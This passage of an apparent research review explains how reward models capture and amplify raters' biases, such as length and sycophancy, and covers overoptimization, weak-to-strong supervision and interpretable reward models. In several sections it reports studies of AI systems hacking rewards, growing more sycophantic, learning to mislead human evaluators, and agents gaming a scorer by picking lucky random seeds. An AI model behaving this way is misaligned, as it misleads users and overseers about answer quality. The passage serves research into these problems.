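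Judges have beaten their models by a wide margin in some tasks. In one study, clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from Rorschach results, and the models were less accurate than the judges by 0.14 to 0.19. Yet in the Rorschach experiment by Hammond's student, which involved much the same task, the models were more accurate than the clinicians by 0.05. The models in the first study had ten cues and only 30 cases to learn from, so poorly estimated weights may partly explain why they did worse.

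Sometimes a single unusual fact should override everything else. Psychologists call such a fact a broken-leg cue, after Meehl's example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. The formula can't account for his broken leg, but any person would see that the formula no longer applies.

Rare facts have little effect on a correlation, even when they are important. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a hidden flaw that lowers its quality by three standard deviations. A rater who noticed every one of these flaws, but could tell nothing else about the answers, would have an achievement of only about 0.09. But if the flaw is a dangerous dose in medical advice, noticing it may matter more than ranking all the ordinary answers correctly. A model can therefore correlate better with quality than a rater does and still be the worse choice.

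People also see broken legs where there are none. If the rater in this example wrongly suspected 1% of the sound answers, there would be about ten false alarms for every real flaw. Yu and Kuncel argue that judges have many more opportunities to make ordinary errors than to use a rare insight, and that a vivid warning sign can lead them to neglect more relevant information. The experts they studied may have had information beyond the seven ratings, such as test results and work history, but still did worse than a formula that weighted the ratings equally.

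Bail judges also have information that an algorithm lacks. Kleinberg and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a gang tattoo that a judge can see in court but does not appear in the data. To look for such knowledge, they trained a model on the defendants released by the most lenient judges, then used it to predict the behavior of those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been unusually good at spotting signs of risk missing from the data, the people they released would have been safer than the data indicated, and the model would have underestimated the risk of the other group. Its predictions were about right. The test can't rule out useful private knowledge that lenient and strict judges share.

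A person and a formula can also divide the work. The person can record an unusual fact, which can then be added to the formula as another cue or used to send the case to someone for review. Yu and Kuncel also suggest using a formula to narrow the field before experts choose among the best candidates, or adding the expert's overall rating to the formula as another cue.

Organizations may still reject a formula that makes fewer mistakes than their staff. Dawes saw one hospital try Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis and then abandon it because its errors seemed obvious. The hospital would have needed to count its clinicians' errors too to know whether the formula was less accurate than they were.

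## What a reward model keeps and removes from its raters' judgments

Training a reward model is judgmental bootstrapping on a large scale. The labels are the judgments, and the reward model is the captured policy, which scores new answers in the raters' place. By Goldberg's argument, it could be more accurate than the raters. But Goldberg fitted a separate weighted sum to each clinician's judgments, while a reward model is a neural network fitted to the judgments of many raters at once.

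Because of this pooling, a reward model is closer to a model of Goldberg's composite judge than to a model of a single judge. The composite averaged 29 ratings of each profile, which left little noise for its model to remove. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so a reward model can remove much more.

A reward model removes noise by combining information from different pairs. If it estimated a single weight on length from 10,000 close comparisons, the standard error of that weight would be about 0.02, however often raters made mistakes. Raters' opposite tastes also cancel out if the model has no record of who gave each label.

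### Habits that a weighted sum leaves out

A linear model of a rater drops any part of the rater's judgment that does not fit a weighted sum, but a neural network can learn much of what the linear model drops. For example, a neural network could exactly reproduce the rule that chatbots should refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. It could also learn a bad rule, such as trusting precise figures in any text that looks scientific.

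If a network learned everything stable in a rater's judgments and none of the random error, its correlation with quality would be r_a/√ρ, where ρ is the reliability of the judgments. This is the standard correction for unreliable measurement, but here it gives the accuracy of an actual model. A linear model's accuracy is still G·R_e.

The rater in the running example has an R_s of 0.8, so the weighted sum doesn't explain 36% of the variance in the judgments. The best choice of model depends on what that 36% consists of.

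| Judgments outside the weighted sum | Rater | Linear model | Ideal neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Half random, half stable habits unrelated to quality | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Half random, half stable and partly valid (C = 0.3) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

If the rater always marks down answers that open with a greeting, the network learns this habit, which makes it less accurate than a simple regression. But the network also retains useful knowledge that the regression loses, such as a rater's ability to notice contradictions between paragraphs. Experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data had a much higher C than novices, so a flexible reward model probably benefits more from expert raters.

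### A more accurate rater can train a worse model

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a more general account of which errors a model inherits. They study a "student" that learns from a supervisor's scores. In the simplest case, the student finds the closest match to those scores among the functions it can represent. With unlimited data, its mean squared error is then the sum of two parts:

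student's error = part of the truth it cannot represent + part of the supervisor's error it can represent

The student is more accurate than its supervisor if it leaves out more error than truth. Similarly, under Goldberg's condition, a model of a judge is more accurate than the judge if it leaves out more inconsistency than valid knowledge.

It follows that a developer can't choose raters by accuracy alone. Here are two hypothetical raters, with errors measured as mean squared error:

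| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Error the model can learn, such as a preference for length | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Error it cannot learn | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Rater's total error | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Part of quality the model cannot represent | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward model's error | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Rater A trains the better reward model even though rater B is more accurate. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two scenarios, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

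Comparing supervisors with each other can't reveal an error they all share. Li and Cai construct two scenarios that can't be told apart without correct answers. Training on the first supervisor's scores makes the student more accurate than that supervisor in one scenario and less accurate in the other. The number of correct answers needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's representation.

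The proofs assume squared error and a learner whose output is linear in the labels, and fine-tuning a language model meets neither condition. Their general lesson still suggests that training is unlikely to filter out bias, because a large language model can represent almost any pattern in a text, and length is one of the easiest to represent.

### Why more labels stop helping

Suppose all raters share a policy that favors the better answer on 80% of pairs and a worse but longer answer on the other 20%. Each rater also departs from the policy at random 20% of the time. A single label is right if the rater follows the policy on a pair where it is right or departs from it on a pair where it is wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The majority label from five raters matches the policy 94% of the time.

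| Source of the verdict | Right where the policy is right | Right where the policy is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Majority of five raters | 94% | 6% | 77% |
| Perfect model of the policy | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The model is 12 percentage points more accurate than a single rater, but it is wrong about every pair in which the longer answer is worse. Individual raters got some of those pairs right only because they applied their usual rule inconsistently, so removing the inconsistency also removed those correct answers.

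If the model learns the policy perfectly, more labels cannot raise it above 80%. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a regression model trained on biased labels. The model's estimates are not statistically consistent, which means they do not converge on the truth as the data grow.

The ceiling exists because the raters share the bias. If each rater's bias instead affected an independent set of pairs, a single label would still be right 68% of the time, but the majority of five would be right 81% of the time, and adding more raters would bring that close to 100%. A varied pool of raters therefore helps only to the extent that their biases differ.

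### Why held-out human labels cannot settle the question

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs it ranks in the same order as the ground-truth reward. In practice, developers often use held-out human labels as the ground truth, so the test measures agreement with raters, and a model that corrects the raters' bias gets a lower score.

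| Reward model in the example above | Picks the better answer | Matches a held-out label |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the raters' policy | 80% | 80% |
| Corrects half of the policy's errors | 90% | 74% |
| Always picks the better answer | 100% | 68% |

The test ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order. Using the majority vote of five raters as the test label widens the gap, so that the copy scores 94% and the model that is always right scores 77%. Cleaner human labels are more reliable evidence of the raters' policy, but they contain the same bias.

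Translation researchers have seen such a reversal in practice. They rank automatic metrics, programs that score translations, by how well the scores agree with human evaluations. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that the standard evaluation gave more weight to conveying the meaning than to fluent writing. One metric clearly beat another under that evaluation but lost to it once the researchers balanced the two qualities.

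The same problem affects safety research that uses preference data as ground truth. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and measured how many of the strong model's errors were "blind-spot deception", in which the strong model is confidently wrong and the weak one is unsure. The variance of the strong model's scores was the best warning sign they tested. But they used human preferences to decide when a model was wrong, so a model that confidently and correctly preferred a short answer could count as deceptive if the raters had preferred the long one.

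### Tests against an outside standard

To learn whether a reward model is more accurate than its raters, researchers must score both against answers that the raters did not supply. Few direct tests like this exist for chatbot reward models.

The closest experiments are in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a Llama model to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses, using 2,048 pairs with one human label each. On new pairs, it matched the majority verdict of four people 65.5% of the time. They also had the original Llama model label the training pairs itself, by searching for a set of labels that were logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. A model trained on those labels matched the majority 68.0% of the time, so the human labels were not the best available training data even when judged by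 agreement with people. But the test compares two sets of training labels rather than a model with its raters, and the majority verdict of four people may reflect a bias they share.

Another experiment asked which of two blog posts a man had written, and judged answers by the bloggers' self-reported gender rather than by raters' opinions. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on test examples, while models that learned from correct labels reached about 80%. Models prompted with the annotators' labels were less accurate than the models that learned from correct labels. But the prompts used only 48 human-labeled examples, and just 53.8% of those labels were correct. This is weak evidence about reward models in general, because a model can hardly recover a judgment policy from so few labels that are so close to chance.

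Wen, Ankner and colleagues also compared the model's own labels with labels that were equally accurate but had errors in random places. The random errors did more harm. The models in this comparison learned from examples in a prompt, which holds too few for random errors to cancel, so the result need not contradict the idea that training removes such errors. The researchers suspect another reason is that the model's own labels fit its existing understanding of the task better.

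Self-labeling also has limits. It did no better than guessing when the researchers secretly preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns of a more serious failure, in which some other feature of the data is more salient to the model than truth and people may be unable to detect it.

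Machine translation has a longer record of scoring people and programs against the same experts. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. A major error usually cost five points and a minor one cost one. They compared the resulting rankings of translation systems with those from a translation conference, which had used crowd workers to rate the Chinese translations and a mix of researchers and translators to rate the German ones. The two rankings correlated only weakly for German and negatively for Chinese. Almost all the automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the conference's ratings did.

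For German, the average metric ordered about 82% of pairs of machine systems as the professionals did, but only about 56% of pairs when the set included human translations. The conference's raters had also undervalued some human translations, ranking a deliberately free paraphrase last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues attribute such rankings to a bias toward literal, easy-to-rate translations.

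These results show that a program can beat human raters, but not that it can do so by learning from them. Some of the metrics only count matching words or characters, and on average these did about as well as the rest.

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) updated the comparison with seven test sets in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* They treated one set of expert annotations as correct and scored other human evaluators and automatic metrics against it. The metrics often ranked as high as the human evaluators or higher. For translations into Spanish, the best metric scored 69% at ordering translations of the same passage, while one set of human evaluations scored 64%.

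Proietti and colleagues doubt that a metric has reached human parity just because it ranks above human evaluators. It may rank higher because it has learned the habits of the particular experts who set the standard. A metric that assesses only fluency even outranked one set of human evaluations, which suggests that the translations differed mostly in fluency. Expert labels are therefore a safer standard for a reward model when the experts must find and justify specific errors, and when the test includes fluent answers that are wrong.

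### When a weaker model plays the rater

Another way to get a criterion is to replace the human raters with a weak AI model on tasks where researchers already know the answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. A model at the level of GPT-4 learned from the labels of a model at the level of GPT-2 and became more accurate than its teacher. Researchers measure the improvement as the performance gap recovered:

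PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, a student that scores 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

These gains differ from Goldberg's because a fixed weak model gives a pair the same label every time, so there is no day-to-day inconsistency to average out. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theories: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training has stronger or different regularization, or its training stops before it has absorbed all the teacher's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) emphasizes complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% might produce a student with 75%, because each has learned things the other has not. Goldberg's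 regressions were fitted only to the clinicians' ratings, but a reward model starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of other text.

This prior knowledge does not protect the student from its teacher's mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' experiments on reward modeling, strong students overfitted to their weak teachers' errors. They warn that a student may imitate systematic errors that are easy to learn, and a preference for longer answers fits that description. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students of weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct labels. Confidently wrong labels are especially harmful when the student is later used on a different kind of data.

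In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to pick random seeds that happened to score well. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when the researchers adapted another of the agents' top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and production data, it improved accuracy by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

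Even a PGR of 1 on chat preferences would mean only that the student did as well as one trained on the original preference labels, which may be biased. A tiny language model is also a questionable stand-in for a person, because many of its mistakes probably come from gaps in knowledge that a stronger model can fill, whereas people may share stable tastes that a stronger model will learn.

### When a shared preference counts as an error

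The analysis so far assumes that an answer's quality is a fact that raters can get wrong. For many ratings, it is unclear whether such a fact exists. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that this depends on why developers consult raters, and distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can act as an authority that decides how the system should behave.

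Each role gives a different verdict on a shared preference for long answers.

| Role of the raters | When the preference is an error |
|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | The designers would not share it |
| Evidence about facts | Longer answers are no more correct |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | The community does not share it |
| Authority | Only if it falls outside what the raters may decide |

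Coyne finds all three roles in published work. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they marked down prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic mostly let its crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence. Authority is the most demanding role, because the designers must agree to be bound by the raters' judgments and the raters must be a random or representative sample of the public, which a handful of contractors hired for their availability would not be.

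The role also determines how to combine labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. If developers take the majority of five raters before training, A wins 68% of the time, and the score difference that the reward model learns grows from 0.41 to 0.77. This increase is harmless if disagreement is just noise around the designers' view, but it is a distortion if the developers wanted to measure the share of people who prefer A.

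For questions of fact, Coyne suggests that agreement between raters is a sign that they are converging on a real standard, and that Condorcet's jury theorem may justify taking the majority view. The theorem says that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, but only if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently. In the 80/20 example, raters are right only 20% of the time when the longer answer is worse, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Two raters agree on 68% of those pairs, the same rate as on the other pairs, so the agreement rate doesn't reveal these errors.

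A developer who wants factual accuracy therefore needs some answers that experts have checked, even if there are too few to train on. For matters of style, the designers can label a test set themselves. But if the raters are there to represent a community's preferences or decide on its behalf, the right test is held-out labels from a representative sample of that community. In that case, the reward model can still be more accurate than a single rater, who may make a mistake or hold an unusual view, but not more accurate than the group's settled preference.

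Raters who are asked only which answer is better may be doing several of these jobs at once. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities and giving each a suitable role. Judging whether a medicine dose is correct calls for evidence from people who know, while the designers can decide the chatbot's tone. A single overall label combines both, so a reward model trained on it can't separate a rater's mistake about the dose from a legitimate preference about the tone.

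## What happens when an AI system is optimized against the raters' cue weights

Developers use a reward model's scores to train the chatbot that writes the answers, so the answers change in response to the scores. If the reward model gives weight to length, the chatbot learns to write longer answers, and length may then be a worse sign of quality than it was when the raters made their choices. Goldberg's patients, by contrast, had filled in their questionnaires before he modeled the clinicians, and nobody rewrote the answers to change the models' output. Yu and Kuncel's data on job candidates were also fixed before the modeling began.

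### When optimization helps

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that reward and quality are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that they correlate r. An answer with reward R then has an expected quality of r × R, so

expected gain in quality = r × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

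The expected maximum of n = 16 independent standard normal draws is 1.77. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, models of judges correlated 0.64 with the criterion on average, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves.

| Answers to choose from | Expected maximum | Quality gain, r = 0.64 | Quality gain, r = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.81 | 1.56 |

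The model's advantage over the judge grows with the number of answers to choose from.

Quality rises less than reward because some answers score well for reasons unrelated to quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If this were the only problem, more optimization would always improve quality, though with diminishing returns.

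### How a cue loses its validity

In the running example, the rater weighs length and signs of correctness equally, but only the signs of correctness predict quality. Suppose the two cues correlate 0.5 in the original chatbot's answers, perhaps because a full explanation takes more words. Because of this correlation, length correlates 0.4 with quality, and the scores of a reward model that copies the rater's weights correlate 0.69 with quality.

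Adding words is much easier than being right. Suppose the training needed to raise signs of correctness by one standard deviation could instead raise length by four. Because the reward is the sum of the two cues, padding would raise it four times as much.

| Answer | Signs of correctness | Length | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average original answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 16 original answers | 1.53 | 1.53 | 3.06 | 1.22 |
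| After training, harmless padding | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| After more training, padding with mistakes | −0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.4 |

The weights are the same in every row. Picking the best of 16 improves quality because the original chatbot's longer answers also tend to be more correct. Padding adds length without making answers more correct, so among the trained chatbot's answers, length has no correlation with quality, or a negative one if the padding introduces mistakes. In lens-model terms, length has lost its validity as a cue, but its utilization hasn't changed.

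Best-of-n sampling is less prone to this problem because it can only select from answers the original chatbot writes, although a very large n will include unusual ones. Reinforcement learning can make the chatbot produce answers it would almost never have written before.

Gao and colleagues also use length as an example and describe two ways it can mislead. Longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the reward model's training data but not beyond that range. Or informativeness may make answers both longer and better, in which case added length alone doesn't improve them.

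Whether new labels can correct a mistaken weight depends on whether it comes from the reward model or from the raters. A reward model may reward length only because the long answers in its training data were usually correct. In that case, raters who saw a padded answer would mark it down, and their new labels would correct the model. But the rater in the running example likes length for its own sake and would prefer the padded answer too, so new labels from that rater would not correct the model.

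### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization means pushing the reward so high that quality falls. To measure it cheaply, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as true quality and used its comparisons of pairs of answers as training labels for smaller reward models. They then optimized chatbots against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

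They measured how far each chatbot had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for n = 16. The unit is the nat. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

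α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. The researchers had to estimate both from the data. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline smaller. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more, though the researchers compared only two sizes.

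Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline occurs because the chatbot's answers move outside the range of the reward model's training data. Their experiment cannot show what happens when raters reward the wrong things, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. They acknowledge such rater errors as a separate source of overoptimization.

### From a slight preference to a habit

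Optimization can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze a chatbot that maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original. If agreeing with the user adds a fixed amount g to an answer's reward and is otherwise unrelated to the reward, their result simplifies to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(g/λ)

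where λ is the size of the drift penalty. Suppose agreement has the same effect as the strongest feature in Sharma and colleagues' regression, a 56% preference or a reward difference of 0.24, and the original chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the odds rise elevenfold and the chatbot agrees 73% of the time. This is the theoretical optimum, and actual training may stop well short of it.

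If the reward instead favors correcting the user, agreement becomes rarer by the same formula. To see how often each happens, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

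They then tried best-of-n sampling with a different chatbot. As n grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward had favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Averaging across all prompts could completely hide the increase in the first group.

Even the average reward for a single prompt can be misleading under heavy optimization. When n is large, best-of-n sampling can select an agreeing answer even if most agreeing answers score poorly, because a few have extremely high rewards. An analyst who has estimated an average weight on agreement therefore also needs to examine the highest-scoring answers.

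### Explanations that people preferred

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on how optimizing for preferences affects people's decisions. Participants judged whether short social-media posts were written by a human or an AI. With each post, they saw a few hints from a language model, such as "Look for" followed by a type of phrasing, but the hints did not state a verdict.

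The researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations from 1,819 people, fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to them, and trained the language model Qwen 3.6 against it. In 550 new comparisons, people preferred Qwen's explanations to those from leading commercial models without this training 62.2% of the time.

Another 1,277 people then judged 678 new posts with one kind of explanation or none. The table shows their estimated accuracy, adjusted for differences among participants and among posts.

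| Explanations | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Untrained Qwen | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| Trained on human preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Trained to classify the posts correctly | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Trained to improve human decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The preferred explanations helped people recognize human writing but not AI writing. A language model classified fewer than 40% of the preferred explanations for AI-written posts as pointing to signs of AI authorship. They more often pointed to features that readers associate with people, such as informal or emotional language. Among the explanations trained to improve decisions, 81.4% pointed to the correct answer.

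This may be because the raters favored longer explanations more strongly than correct ones. In the preference data, when two explanations of an AI-written post pointed in opposite directions, raters chose the one that pointed to AI only 50.8% of the time (a Bradley–Terry score difference of 0.03). When one explanation was more than 50 words longer than the other, they chose the longer one 58.7% of the time (a difference of 0.35). The raters could barely tell human from AI writing themselves, so they had little basis for rewarding the correct explanation.

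Quality stalled here rather than fell. Accuracy was slightly higher with the preference-trained explanations than with untrained ones from the same model, but only 97 people saw the preference-trained version, so the estimate is imprecise. The website also did not offer all the conditions at the same time, which weakens the comparison. Still, the gap of almost ten percentage points between training on preferences and training on decisions is large, and it shows that a developer can infer little about usefulness from whether people like the result.

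### Penalizing the cue

An obvious way to discourage a chatbot from padding its answers is to subtract from the reward for each extra word. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this by training a small Llama chatbot against a public reward model with no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one. They repeated each run four times.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
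|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made the answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and a measure of sycophancy did not change.

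Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the chatbot shifted from one cue to another. Penalizing length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly treats wordiness, sycophancy and invented reasoning as complementary ways of raising the reward. But shorter answers may also leave less room to work through a question, which could lower accuracy even if the reward model gave no weight to confidence.

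A test on a fixed set of answers can miss such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a corrected reward model can improve one chatbot and harm another, depending on what each chatbot wrote before training, even though its results on such a test are identical. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. A developer who measured cue weights on old answers should therefore measure the cues, including those nobody meant to change, and their validity again on the optimized chatbot's answers. The same applies to reward models redesigned to ignore length.

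### Collecting new labels

Developers can also ask raters to compare the trained chatbot's answers, retrain the reward model on the new labels, and repeat. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a small chatbot and a simulated rater. The gap between the reward and the simulated rater's scores shrank with each round, but for most methods the gains leveled off after three rounds. A chatbot trained in a single round collapsed to an average score below zero once it had drifted about 200 nats. By the fourth round, chatbots restarted from the original model each round kept positive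 scores at that distance, though some overoptimization remained.

Keeping the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample. Restarting from the original chatbot was also more reliable than continuing from the latest version, because an overoptimized chatbot was hard to repair.

The simulated rater in this experiment also defined true quality, so its new labels were always right. New labels from people who like padding would only reflect that preference.

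### Limiting drift

Most developers already penalize drift from the original chatbot. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. It could prevent a decline, but it did not produce better answers at any given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues also warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter a chatbot's behavior greatly while adding little to the measured drift. The penalty applies whether the chatbot is learning to pad its answers or to make them correct.

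How much drift to allow depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat each possible answer's quality as an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. They prove that, after M comparisons and a drift of K nats,

gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more drift can't raise this ceiling and only more data can. Developers don't know p, so the formula doesn't tell them exactly where to stop. It does suggest how the limit should grow: ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

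Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and up to 300,000 comparisons. They used smaller reward models to choose among as many as 8,192 answers and recorded the highest quality reached. That quality grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. The data clearly ruled out growth proportional to M or √M, although for the smallest reward model they could not distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. In either case, extra labels bring slowly diminishing gains. Because the noise was random, the experiment does not show what happens when raters share a bias.

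### Rewarding what can be checked

For some tasks, developers can replace the raters' verdicts with a test of whether the answer is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares the two approaches. Training on an imperfect reward taught a chatbot to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. Rewarding it for correctness instead raised its accuracy, while evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. Their approval of wrong answers also increased far less than it had with the imperfect reward.

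Training a model on a checkable reward improves only what the reward measures. On question-answering tasks, the chatbot trained for correctness gave unconvincing explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Similarly, the model that Shu and colleagues trained to classify posts correctly was right 85.6% of the time, but people who read its explanations were right only 54.7% of the time.

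Their most successful method rewarded explanations for leading people to the right decision. Since they could not ask people about every explanation during training, they fitted a model to 21,263 earlier decisions and used its predictions as the reward. The model predicted that people who read the explanations optimized against it would be right 71.2% of the time, but they were right 63.7% of the time before statistical adjustment. For explanations from three other training methods, its predictions were accurate or too low. Optimization had favored explanations that the model overrated, even though the reward was aimed at the right outcome and the explanations did help.

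## Building reward models that separate cues, raters and errors

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. If a padded answer scores too high, a developer can't tell from the score whether the model gives too much weight to length, a few raters love long answers, or many raters mistook padding for substance. Researchers have built reward models that distinguish these explanations, and have also tried to change how raters judge answers.

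### Reward models with readable weights

A reward model is easier to inspect if its last step is a weighted sum of features that people can recognize. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gets such features from a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Many items respond to one recognizable thing, such as programming or insults.

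Zhang and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on 50 million text sequences, using activity from the middle layer of a Llama model. They then discarded the layers above it, froze the autoencoder, and trained the lower layers and one weight per feature on ordinary preference pairs. The resulting model, SARM, calculates the reward as

r = Σ w_i z_i

where z_i is how active feature i is and w_i is its weight. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. This is the weighted sum of policy capturing, except that nobody has to list the cues in advance.

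GPT-4o labeled each feature after reading texts that activated it. A feature labeled as harmful advice had a negative weight, as it should. But the labels can mislead. A feature labeled "ethical considerations" had a positive weight and also responded to a stock offer to answer further questions, so SARM may partly be rewarding a polite ending.

Developers can edit a weight directly. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, good answers to safety questions scored higher and other scores hardly changed. They measured only scores, so the test does not show that the edited model ranked more pairs correctly or would train a safer chatbot.

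Readable weights did not make SARM less accurate overall. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model almost twice its size. On the factuality questions, SARM scored 68.5, slightly below the conventional model's 69.7 and far below GPT-4.1's 82.9.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use sparse autoencoders without retraining the language model. They count how often each feature is active in preferred and in rejected answers, and keep the 128 features with the largest difference in each direction. A small neural network then turns an answer's measurements on these 256 features into a score. With 1,000 training examples, SparseRM was the most accurate on truthfulness of the reward models they compared, and it beat most of the others on safety.

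Choosing features by frequency can miss a preference that depends on the request. If raters want chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, refusals may be equally common among preferred and rejected answers. SparseRM would then drop refusal as a feature, unless the autoencoder has separate features for refusing dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones. The small network can also combine the measurements in nonlinear ways, so no single weight describes a feature's effect.

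### What removing length removes

If a developer finds a large weight on length and sets it to zero, other features can still carry the preference for length. Retraining the model without length will shift more of that preference onto those features. In the Chatbot Arena regression, the weight on lists more than tripled when length was left out.

Removing length can also discard valid information. Suppose quality depends equally on correctness and completeness, which are uncorrelated, and the reward model measures correctness but not completeness. Length correlates 0.6 with completeness in the original chatbot's answers, so it provides information about quality that the reward model otherwise lacks. After training, the chatbot pads its answers and that correlation disappears.

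| Reward | Correlation with quality, original answers | Correlation with quality, padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
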